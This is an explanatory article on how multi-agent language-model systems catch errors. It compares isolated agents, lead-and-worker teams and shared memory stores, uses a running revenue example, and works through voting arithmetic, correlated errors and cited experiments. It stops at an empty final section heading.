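# Separate evidence or shared memory: how multi-agent AI systems catch errors

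## What agents share and what they keep apart

A multi-agent AI system sets several language models, or several copies of one model, to work on a single task. This can save time and help catch errors. If two agents investigate the same question and disagree, at least one is wrong, and whoever runs the system knows to check again. How well this works depends on what the agents share while they work. Agents can contradict one another when they gather and judge evidence separately. A shared memory lets them combine facts that no single agent holds, but it also exposes all of them to any mistake it contains.

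### Agents, contexts and memory

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, usually with tools. It requests a web search or a calculation, receives the result, and then chooses its next request. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the model developer Anthropic, describes most agents as just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an agent as a model, a set of permitted tool calls, an internal memory, and a decision function that maps the history so far to the next action. Each step adds an action and its result to the history, and the system cuts the history when it outgrows the model's text limit.

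That history and the instructions make up the agent's context, the text the model reads when it produces its next output. The agent has only this text and what the model learned in training to work from. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the history visible to an agent may include other agents' messages or the state of a shared workspace, depending on the design. In practice, then, designers decide what agents share by choosing which text goes into each agent's context.

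An agent's report is what it states about the question for others to use. An aggregator combines several reports into one answer, and may be a fixed rule, another model or a person. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) mentions majority voting, averaging confidence scores and deferring to the most specialized agent. It advises developers to choose a method before running agents in parallel, because otherwise they may collect conflicting outputs with no way to resolve them.

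Shared memory is a store that several agents read from and write to, such as a common document, database or message board. The benchmark *PiSAs* (2026) uses simple forms of private and shared memory. With private memory, each agent condenses what it has seen into a note that only it can read, and the note replaces the raw material in its context. With shared memory, the notes go into one store, and the system appends the store's contents to every agent's context. Larger stores need a retrieval step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's context as the combined results of two searches, one of its private store and one of the shared store, both using that agent's own query. Two agents with access to the same store can therefore have quite different text in their contexts.

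Before a second agent can use a fact, some agent must write it down, the store must keep it through later revisions, and the second agent must retrieve it. In the experiments of *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), retrieval seldom failed once an agent knew that an entry existed. When a list showed an agent another agent's entry, the agent went on to read it in 213 of 215 cases in one implementation and 280 of 286 in the other. Agents were less reliable at writing entries. Without a generic workflow instruction, three quarters of the agents running on gpt-6-astra, an OpenAI model, never wrote down their own intermediate result after finding the store empty.

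### One question under three arrangements

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, must find an invented company's revenue for last year. The true figure is 420 million dollars, but the company's annual filing lists 480 million because somebody mistyped a digit. A journalist copied that figure into a news article. The company also published four quarterly statements, with revenues of 95, 100, 105 and 120 million, which add up to 420 million. To keep the comparison simple, A always opens the filing, B the article and C the quarterly statements.

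| Arrangement | A's context | B's context | C's context | Material for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | Question, filing | Question, article | Question, quarterly statements | Three figures: 480, 480, 420 |
| Lead and workers | Subtask, filing | Subtask, article | Subtask, quarterly statements | Three summaries, with 420 only if C includes it |
| Shared store | Question, filing, entries by B and C | Question, article, entries by A and C | Question, quarterly statements, entries by A and B | Whatever the store holds when work stops |

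With isolated agents, the system sends the whole question to all three, and none of them sees another's work. *DarkForest* (2026) applies this strictly, giving its agents no candidate answers, confidence values or reasoning from their peers. A parser then puts the answers into a standard form and groups the equivalent ones, so "480 million" and "0.48 billion" would count as the same candidate. In the revenue example, a majority vote picks 480, which is wrong. An aggregator can still act on the disagreement if its rule is to investigate splits rather than just count votes. If all three agents had opened the filing, the aggregator would have received 480 three times and had no disagreement to investigate.

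A lead agent with workers divides the question instead. It assigns the filing to A, press coverage to B and the quarterly statements to C, waits for their results and writes the answer. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) explains that in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, each worker has its own context and returns distilled findings, which keeps the lead's context free for the main task. Evidence can be lost when findings are distilled. If C returns "the quarters total 420 million", the lead has both figures and can compare them. If C returns "sales rose in every quarter", which is also true, the lead can't see the contradiction. A and B can't repair the loss, because one worker's findings reach another only if the lead passes them on. Anthropic warns that critical details often drop out after several such handoffs.

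Kim and colleagues describe a real system similar to this one. On a benchmark of tasks for entry-level financial analysts, one agent covered regulation and news, another covered company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and a lead combined their findings. Teams with a lead averaged 0.631, against 0.349 for single agents, a relative gain of about 81 per cent. The score measures factual correctness, so it does not show how often the lead received conflicting findings or what it did with them.

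Agents with a shared store don't need a lead agent. Each agent reads the store, acts on what it finds and writes back its own findings. This continues until time runs out, new findings stop, or an agent assigned to check decides that the store contains a sufficient answer. In the example, C can read A's entry of 480 million while the quarterly statements are still in its context, add up the quarters and notice that they fall 60 million short. No isolated agent in the example sees both figures. But C may also assume that 480 million is correct and not add up the quarters. B may find that the article matches A's entry and add the words "confirmed by press coverage". The store would then hold two entries based on the same typing error.

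### The same choice in computer architecture

Designers of computers with many processors have long had to choose between one common memory and many local ones. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to agents. In shared memory, all agents use one pool, which makes reuse easy, but without coordination they overwrite one another, read stale information or rely on inconsistent versions of a fact. In distributed memory, each agent owns a local store and synchronizes selectively. This isolates agents and scales better, but the stores diverge. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, adds a drawback that matters for checking. Useful discoveries may stay with the agent that made them, while others decide without the relevant evidence.

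In these terms, isolated agents have distributed memory and synchronize only when they hand in their answers, while a lead and its workers synchronize through summaries. Yu and colleagues place most real systems between the extremes, with local working memory and a few shared items. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes one such mixture, in which agents keep the records of their own experiences private but share the procedures they have learned.

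Yu and colleagues stress that the comparison with hardware has a limit. A consistency model for processors specifies when and in what order one processor's writes become visible to the others. Agents need such rules and also a way to reconcile entries that conflict in meaning. For example, a database can hold an annual figure of 480 million and, in other places, four quarterly figures that don't add up to it. The entries don't collide technically, so only an agent that adds up the quarters will find the conflict. According to Yu and colleagues, whose paper argues a position and reports no experiments, nobody has yet formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory.

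When two entries compete for the same place, the store needs a rule to resolve the conflict, and that rule can destroy the evidence of a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists several. Under "last write wins", whichever of 420 million and 480 million is written later erases the other. A rule that accepts any fact on which two of three agents agree would commit 480 million. Merging by confidence, with equal weights for the two entries, would produce 450 million, a figure that appears in no document. A store that keeps every version retains both numbers. Some designs go further, such as the append-only log in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), where agents cannot edit a faulty entry and must resolve any published failure that bears on their own solution before they submit it.

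### Model, evidence root, context and conclusion

"Sharing" can refer to at least four different things, and a system may share any of them without the others.

All the agents may use the same model. If that model tends to misread tables in thousands as tables in millions, agents A, B and C will all tend to make that mistake, however carefully the system separates their contexts.

An evidence root is an original observation or document from which one or more reports derive. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a working test, which is to trace where each source's support for the claim ultimately comes from. Reposts and paraphrases share the root of whatever they repeat, and a summary saying that several outlets report something has no root of its own. Separate interviews, measurements or datasets count as separate roots.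 By this test, A and B have different documents but the same root. C has a different root as far as the typing error is concerned, although a mistake in the company's ledgers could have entered both the filing and the quarterly statements.

Agents share context when they read each other's messages or a common store. They share conclusions when they report the same answer, and an aggregator that receives only the answers can detect only shared conclusions. Three reports of 420 million would be strong support for that figure if they came from different models working alone on separate records, but they might instead come from three copies of one model reading the same document. *DarkForest* keeps its agents' contexts completely separate but still does not assume that the agents are statistically independent, since they may share training data or architecture.

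Agents that share a model or sources can make correlated errors, meaning that they err together more often than they would if they failed independently. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) warns that agents with the same base model, prompt template or document collection can create a false majority, and its method scales down their votes so that the group counts as roughly one. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), sharing a tool or an intermediate result also makes three messages worth less than three independent ones. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) examines the case where many reports rest on a single original source.

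### Two meanings of "independent agents"

"Independent agents" can mean agents that repeat the same task so their answers can be compared, or agents that do different parts of a task and never check one another. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls the first "voting" and the second "sectioning". Only voting creates a check by design. If agent A reports revenue, B reports costs and C reports the number of employees, their answers cannot conflict, so an error in A's figure passes into the result unchecked.

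Kim and colleagues tested an "Independent" design in which an aggregator joined the agents' outputs together without voting on or comparing them, a choice meant to isolate the effect of working in parallel. Across six benchmarks, with the same computing budget as a single agent, this design succeeded on 37.0 per cent of tasks on average, against 46.6 per cent for single agents. The paper's abstract also reports that it amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for a design with a lead agent. The factor of 17.2 is an estimate of extra computational work due to coordination failures, which the researchers derived from records of the runs. Measured by failed tasks, their multi-agent designs made about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents. The experiment tested agents whose work nobody compares, so it does not show how well the same agents would have done with an aggregator that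 looked for disagreement.

### Accuracy, detection and correction

Accuracy is how often the final answer is right. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, and correction is replacing it with what is right. A system can be good at one and poor at another. Three agents that all happened to open the quarterly statements would be accurate about the revenue but have no way to detect a mistake. An aggregator that receives 480, 480 and 420 can detect a problem and still choose 480. To correct the figure, somebody must trace the numbers to their documents and find out which document is wrong.

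Agreement among replicas, copies of the same agent on the same task, shows mainly that the agents are consistent. Repetition helps against slips that vary from run to run, such as an arithmetic mistake that only one copy makes, but not against an error in the material they all receive or a misunderstanding they all have from their training. If the filing wrongly gives a figure of 480 million, a more careful agent is more likely to report that figure, so better agents would agree more consistently on the wrong answer.

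Agents can also fail to catch an error when they already have evidence that contradicts it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They define a fault as the cause, an error as the resulting wrong state, and a failure as the breach of what the user asked for. In the revenue example, the fault would be the mistyped digit, the error an agent's acceptance of 480 million, and the failure the delivery of that figure to the user. In 68 of the runs (72 per cent), a message or observation contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it; in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged.

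Deviations were flagged in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the wrong state. The typical response was a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind it. Full repairs were unlikely to appear in the data, however, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and recorded the earliest fault in each whose consequences lasted to the end. They did find errors that agents later repaired, in a few runs where human annotators had blamed a different step. A language model made all the study's annotations, and the study did not measure how closely human readers would agree with them.

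## The case for keeping evidence separate

Advocates of separate agents argue that a system can notice an error only if something independent of the error disagrees with it. A model that has misread a figure can easily find nothing wrong when it checks its own summary, because the check repeats the misreading. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) describes this as a problem of shared failure modes. If whatever led a model to a wrong answer also leads it to approve that answer, its approval is weak evidence that the answer is right. Brilliant proposes separating the production of an answer from its evaluation and keeping the reasoning behind the answer out of the judge's context.

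### Disagreement as an alarm

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and all three are right in 72.9 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). They disagree in the remaining 27 per cent. If all three instead rely on the same reading from a shared store, that reading is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the agents add no mistakes of their own, then all three are wrong in 10 per cent of cases and they never disagree.

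| Outcome | Three independent agents | Three agents relying on one stored reading |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 72.9% | 90% |
| One wrong, two right | 24.3% | 0% |
| Two wrong, one right | 2.7% | 0% |
| All wrong | 0.1% | 10% |

A majority vote among the independent agents gives the wrong answer in 2.8 per cent of cases, against 10 per cent for the agents with the stored reading. Errors that pass without any disagreement are a hundred times as common with the stored reading. The drawback of independence is that somebody has to look into a disagreement in 27 per cent of cases, and the majority is right in nine out of ten of those.

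Agreement is also stronger evidence when the agents are independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a general rule that an independent check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of how often the check accepts right answers to how often it accepts wrong ones. In the paper's example, one agent's answer starts with odds of 9 to 1 of being right. A second agent agrees with right answers 90 per cent of the time and with wrong ones 10 per cent of the time, so its agreement multiplies the odds by nine, to 81 to 1. If a third agent with the same rates also agrees, the odds rise to 729 to 1. Agents that copy a stored reading agree with it whether it is right or wrong, so their ratio is one and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many of them agree.

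Brilliant applies similar reasoning to a model that reviews its own work. If the reviewer accepts 99 per cent of wrong answers, its approval can multiply the odds that an answer is right by 1.01 at most, even if it accepts every right answer. Asking it again doesn't help when the same blind spot determines every verdict, and anyone who counts the approvals as separate evidence will grow more confident without having learned anything. These results hold only if the reviewer shares the author's blind spots and has no information beyond the answer itself. Brilliant notes that running a program or consulting a source can supply more information, and self-review may then work well.

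Two agents that are both wrong are more likely to disagree when the question has many possible answers. They necessarily give the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, but if each mistypes a revenue figure, they will probably produce different numbers. This advantage disappears when their mistakes have a common cause, as with agents A and B in the revenue example.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

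The vote among three agents is a small case of a theorem named after Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It concerns a jury that chooses between two answers, one of them right. If every juror has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the jurors err independently, then a majority vote of three or more jurors (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases with three jurors, 0.9 per cent with five and 0.3 per cent with seven. Even if each juror is right only 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a jury of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time.

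The result reverses when jurors are right less than half the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 jurors is right in about 2 per cent of cases. Adding agents therefore makes the majority vote less accurate on questions that mislead most of them. If each juror is right exactly half the time, the votes carry no information.

Aksu gives an upper limit on the probability that a majority vote is wrong. For *n* jurors who are each right with probability *p* above one half, the limit is e^(−2n(p−½)²). Each additional juror lowers it by the same proportion. Because the margin over one half is squared, jurors who are right 60 per cent of the time need about sixteen times as many votes to reach the same limit as jurors who are right 90 per cent of the time. Aksu also extends the result to questions with more than two answers, where the right answer can win with less than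 half the votes if each agent is more likely to give it than any particular wrong one.

All of this depends on independence, which copies of one language model often lack.

### Containment

Separate contexts also limit how far a mistake can spread. In a single context, a mistake in one step becomes part of the input to every later step. Brilliant argues that this makes long tasks especially hard to check from that same context, because the drift that produced the mistake also affects the review.

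Suppose agent C adds up the quarterly statements but misreads the last quarter's 120 million as 12 million and gets a total of 372 million. C may then conclude that sales collapsed, look for causes and write about a crisis. If the agents work separately, A and B never see this. They report 480 million, and the conflict with C's figure gives the aggregator a reason to have the quarters added up again. If C had written its finding to shared memory, A and B might have joined the search for causes.

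Separation contains an error only until the agents report. An aggregator that accepts 312 million passes C's mistake on to everything that follows, so the system needs a check at that point. Separation guarantees that the other agents have not adopted the mistake before that check.

Designers can also discard a contaminated context and have a new copy of the same model review the work. The new copy, as Brilliant points out, has no memory of the reasoning that led to the answer, so it can review the work almost as an outsider. Human colleagues remember the argument they made yesterday and may want to defend it.

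### Review in a fresh context

The main evidence that separation helps comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which tested whether models miss their own errors because they lack the knowledge to spot them or because they don't use it. The experiment presented the same error in two ways. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replied. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model continued from there. The error was worded identically in both, so a model that corrected the user but not itself must have had the necessary knowledge.

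Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the share of a model's ability to correct errors that disappears when the error is its own. A model that reaches the right answer in 80 per cent of cases after a user's error but in 20 per cent after its own has a blind spot of 75 per cent. Across 14 openly available models without special training in long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent on questions ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics problems. Tsui attributes the effect largely to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Placing the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average.

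Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly avoid the problem, since an agent that receives another agent's output treats any error in it as someone else's. But two results limit how much a fresh context may add. First, models trained in long reasoning had a small blind spot, and in some cases corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. Second, the average of 64.5 per cent concerns errors that Tsui inserted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as a user's errors, the models caught only between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model could have caught in its own work.

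*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, produced the 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts used in the test, and each contained five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, a measure that is high only if a reviewer finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6 per cent, and second reviews in the original session, with the first review still visible, scored 21.7 per cent. That difference was statistically significant, but the new session's lead over a single review in the original session, which scored 27.1 per cent, was not. The new-session reviewers found slightly fewer of the planted errors than the single-review group (27.1 against 28.3 per cent) but raised fewer false alarms.

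The experiment therefore supports a narrow recommendation that a second review be done in a fresh session rather than the original one. Even this comparison is confounded, because the fresh sessions reviewed in English and the original sessions in Korean. Song also excluded one run because its records might not be unedited model output. With that run included, the fresh session's lead over a single review would have been significant.

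*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a later experiment with the same material that added reviewers from other developers. Two fresh-session reviews by the original model together found 42.7 per cent of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than review by the original model.

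A new session can question an author's assumptions, but it needs the cited paper to discover that a plausible number is not there. Song describes reviewing the first of these papers with its own method. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, including contradictions between the abstract and the tables. Another found that seven of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names, which the earlier session had missed. Yet the first published version still credited Tsui with figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper, an error Song found when checking every citation against its source.

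### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) turn these ideas into a design for a complete system in *The Six Sigma Agent*, named after a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. They start from the problem that small error rates accumulate in long tasks. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step task succeeds in only 36.6 per cent of cases. They assume that individual agents will fail, even with better models, and design the system so that one failure rarely matters.

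A planning component first divides the task into small actions, each with one correct, verifiable result. Several agents, normally five, then carry out the same action in parallel, preferably with models from different developers. The system turns their answers into numerical representations of meaning and groups similar ones, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the largest group has at least 60 per cent of the votes, another model picks the best answer from that group. Otherwise the system adds up to four agents at a time, to a maximum of 13. Only the winning answer goes on to the next action. This is meant to stop a minority's mistakes from affecting later actions.

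The central claim is that several poor agents together can make fewer errors than one good one. If five independent agents are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a single better agent. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million with 13 agents.

The system also uses disagreement to decide when to spend more effort. In one of the paper's examples, a customer's message includes a report of a security vulnerability. Three agents rate it critical and two rate it high. The system adds four agents, the vote becomes six to three for critical, and the split prompts a human review. Across the three business applications in the paper, the system added agents for about 11 per cent of actions.

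The reported error rates are much weaker evidence than they appear because they are predictions for independent agents, not counts of mistakes. Patel and colleagues present them as results from those business applications, but according to an appendix they come from the binomial formula, the same arithmetic as in the jury theorem. The acceptance rule also casts doubt on the figure for 13 agents. Three votes out of five are exactly 60 per cent, so under the published rule a wrong answer with three votes passes without extra agents joining, and the rate for five agents would apply.

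Patel and colleagues do allow for agents failing together, and put the correlation between errors at about 0.08 for models from different families. In their formula for correlated errors, all agents are right or wrong together in that share of cases. If each agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.4 per cent, more than a thousand times the Six Sigma target. The design could still be a large improvement on a single agent, but the result does not support a claim of near-perfect reliability. They accept that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share.

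### Deciding who is right

One objection is that disagreement doesn't reveal who is right. A majority vote can overrule a correct minority, and adding voters can widen the margin against it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* with AgentAuditor, a system that compares the agents' reasoning where it diverges.

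AgentAuditor splits each agent's written reasoning into short steps and arranges them in a tree. Agents whose steps have similar meanings follow the same path, and a new branch begins where an agent does something different. At each fork, an auditor model receives the original question, the steps the branches share and the next few steps of each branch. It chooses a branch by checking the facts and calculations, the logic, the conditions in the question and any added assumptions, with some preference for concise reasoning. It can see how many agents support each branch but is instructed not to judge by popularity. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches with varying levels of support, so that following the majority would not be a reliable shortcut.

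One example is a word problem about pizza. Six friends each want six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each. One agent adds the two kinds of slices together before converting them into pizzas, which doesn't work because the pizzas have different numbers of slices. Another counts Kate, who is ordering the food, as a seventh eater. Both solutions read fluently from beginning to end, but the auditor can see each error by looking at where the agents' reasoning diverges.

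On four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, replacing majority voting with AgentAuditor raised accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points on average. The gain came from cases where most agents were wrong but at least one was right, which majority voting always gets wrong. AgentAuditor chose the right answer in 65 per cent of these cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 82 per cent on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. It also overturned about 3 per cent of correct majorities on GSM8K and 8 per cent on AMC.

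These experiments used small models, with three to eight billion parameters, and the improvement shrank as the models got better. With the strongest model, the improvement on GSM8K was 0.4 to 0.7 points. The agents had also interacted before the final decision, so the results show the value of a better aggregator rather than of complete isolation.

A further test by Yang and colleagues, with three agents that answered separately, also shows how well disagreement signals errors. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the majority answer was right in 77 per cent of cases when all three agents agreed and in 44 per cent when they did not. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the figures were 38 and 25 per cent. Answers were therefore riskier on both sets when the agents disagreed. But by calculation from these figures, the agents were unanimous in about 27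 per cent of the wrong majority answers on TriviaQA and 36 per cent on MuSiQue, and an aggregator that investigated only disagreements would have missed these errors.

When the agents disagreed, AgentAuditor raised accuracy from 44 to 51 per cent on TriviaQA and from 25 to 32 per cent on MuSiQue. It could not do much more because it only selects from the agents' answers, and in roughly four out of five cases where the majority was wrong, no agent had given the right answer.

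The same limit applies when the conflict comes from the documents. In the revenue example, one branch ends in 480 million and the other in 420 million, but neither contains a reasoning mistake for the auditor to find.

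## The case for one shared memory

Keeping agents separate stops them from sharing useful information as well as mistakes. If agent A finds that a company's website blocks automated visitors, B and C will each need several searches to find this out too. If A reports revenue in millions and C reports it in thousands, the combined table can be wrong even though each agent's figures are correct in its own units. If A has a figure that would expose C's mistake, C never sees it. Advocates of shared memory therefore want every agent to see what the others have found, decided and tried.

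### Yan's argument for sharing full traces

Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, made a strong version of this argument in the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025). Yan imagines a lead agent building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. The lead tells one worker to make the background and another to make the bird, and both misunderstand their tasks. The first makes scenery that belongs in a different game, and the second makes a bird that doesn't look or move as it should. The lead then has to combine the results.

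Giving both workers the original request would help, but each would still make many small choices that the request doesn't specify, such as a drawing style. Neither worker can match the other's choices without seeing them. Yan therefore recommends that agents share full traces, the complete record of what an agent read, did and received in return, rather than just messages about the results.

Workers that run at the same time can't read each other's traces, because the traces don't exist yet. Yan therefore prefers a single agent that takes the steps in order and keeps everything in one context. If the task is too long for that, another model condenses the history into its main events and decisions. A shared store is a compromise between this design and separate workers, because agents can work in parallel and post their decisions as they make them.

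Kim and colleagues describe the same problem more generally. A single agent can draw on the whole history at every step, while a team has to compress that history into messages and loses some of it.

One test suggests that agents that share everything will not necessarily overlook the important facts in so much text. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested this by placing the current definition of a payment record among four similar but wrong ones. A large and a small model from Anthropic both picked the right definition in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and the large one did so up to about 280,000. Muku had expected accuracy to fall and reports the hypothesis as failed. The longest version exceeded the small model's limit, so that model failed all five times. Sending only the relevant fact would have taken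 about 155 tokens, but someone would have had to know which fact was relevant.

### Incompatible assumptions

Muku also tested what happens when one programming agent changes code that another depends on. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code. One replaced a field that gave an invoice amount in dollars with one that gave it in cents. The other, whose copy still had the old field, wrote a function to add up invoices. The agents had edited different files, so the merge software reported no conflict, but the combined program was broken.

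Even a more capable agent can't infer a teammate's change that appears nowhere in its context. Without coordination, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs. It also failed in all 15 runs in which the second agent received a warning that a teammate might be editing the relevant file. When the second agent received the exact change in advance, along with a rule that the first agent's work would be merged first, all 15 runs succeeded. The same plan worked in five of five runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex and three of five with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither model succeeded without it.

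This supports Yan's diagnosis more than it supports shared memory as the remedy. The successful agents received a plan before they started, and Muku had specified by hand which files and definitions each task involved. The plan came earlier than the warning and was more specific, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Muku's simulations suggest that timing can be decisive. Warnings worked when agents took turns, but when agents worked at the same time, the warning arrived after they had written the conflicting code. An entry in shared memory would also fail to prevent conflicts if agents read it too late.

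### How failure grows when agents divide the work

Suppose a task has *n* parts, each wrong with probability *p*, and the task fails if any part is wrong. If the errors are independent, all parts are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With five parts and an error rate of 10 per cent for each, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent.

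If a coordinator repairs 80 per cent of the wrong parts, the chance that a given part stays wrong falls from 10 to 2 per cent. The whole task then fails in about 10 per cent of cases (1 − 0.98^5).

| Number of parts | Failure without repair | Failure when a coordinator repairs 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

Unlike an extra voter, each extra agent here does a different part and adds another way to fail.

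The calculation assumes that the coordinator never damages a part that was right. If it also spoils 1 per cent of the right parts, the failure rate for five parts rises from about 10 to 14 per cent. The formula also leaves out mismatches like the one between dollars and cents, where each part is right by the definition its author was given. Five parts form ten pairs. If each pair has an independent 2 per cent chance of a mismatch, mismatches alone make 18 per cent of results fail. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, and at the same rate a mismatch is almost certain. Most real tasks have fewer links between their parts, but the number of possible mismatches still grows faster than the number of agents.

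A coordinator can repair only the errors it detects, so the 80 per cent repair rate depends partly on how much of the agents' evidence reaches the coordinator.

### What the scaling study measured

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and work at a command line. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tested 260 combinations of model, design and task set. Every design had the same tools, the same instructions and the same total amount of computing, so each member of a team could use less computing than a single agent.

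None of the teams was built around a shared memory. The closest design was a group of peers that exchanged messages over several rounds. The relative failure rates in the table are calculated from the average success rates.

| Design | Average success | Failures relative to a single agent | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
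| Independent agents, outputs joined | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers exchanging messages | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Lead and workers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Lead and workers, with some peer messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Teams that communicated did much better than agents whose outputs were simply joined together, but on average they did no better than one agent with everything in its own context. Results varied widely by task. Every kind of team beat the single agent at financial analysis, by 57 to 81 per cent, but did worse in Minecraft, by 39 to 70 per cent. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team with a lead split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although finding the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Yan's advice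 to use a single agent fits this kind of task best.

In the April 2026 version of the study, the amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a lead with workers measure extra computational work. They are therefore consistent with another result in the same version, that independent agents increased factual errors by 4.6 per cent. That increase is relative, so if a single agent made factual errors in 20 per cent of cases, independent agents would make them in about 21 per cent.

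The table's third column shows yet another measure, the failure rate for whole tasks. Kim and colleagues give a range of 1.1 to 1.3 for it, which doesn't match their average success rates for the teams that communicated. Whether we use that range or the success rates, independent agents did not produce 17 times as many wrong answers.

The amplification factor is also a poor predictor of which design will succeed. Peers had a higher factor than a lead with workers (7.8 against 4.4) and succeeded slightly more often. In a statistical model that included the other measures of coordination, the factor had no significant effect of its own, but high amplification did more harm on tasks that a single agent usually completed. Kim and colleagues attribute the differences in performance mainly to efficiency and overhead.

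The results for factual errors favour communication more strongly. Teams in which peers or a lead checked the work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4 per cent fewer in financial analysis. The largest reduction was in omissions, where an agent fails to use something already established. The omission rate was 24.1 per cent among independent agents, 11.2 per cent among peers and 8.3 per cent in teams with a lead, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents. However, coordination failures such as misread messages rose from 1.8 per cent when workers communicated only with a lead to 12.4 per cent when they could also message one another.

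Fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks on average, probably because the teams used so much of a fixed budget on communication. Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. If this is right, teams will help on fewer of these tasks as models improve. But the evidence is uncertain, because the term in their statistical model linking single-agent success to the number of agents was only suggestive after correction for multiple tests.

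### Recorded decisions

Some knowledge can't be recovered by working harder. Muku built a small code repository with two login systems that did the same thing. The team had approved one, but nothing in the code showed which. One agent session recorded the decision in a shared memory. A later session, which knew nothing of the first, had to choose a login system.

The later agents chose the wrong system every time without the memory and never with it. The result was the same for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in five runs each. Agents without the memory described the two systems as tied and guessed, while those with it cited the recorded policy.

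The fall from 100 per cent to zero shows that agents will follow a recorded decision when they have no other basis for choosing, but the size of the effect is specific to this test. Random guessing between two systems would produce ten wrong answers in ten less than once in a thousand trials, so the agents probably shared a preference for the system that the team had rejected. If the team had approved that system instead, the memory might have made no difference. The test also defined the recorded decision as correct, so an agent could do no better than follow it.

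### A record of failed searches

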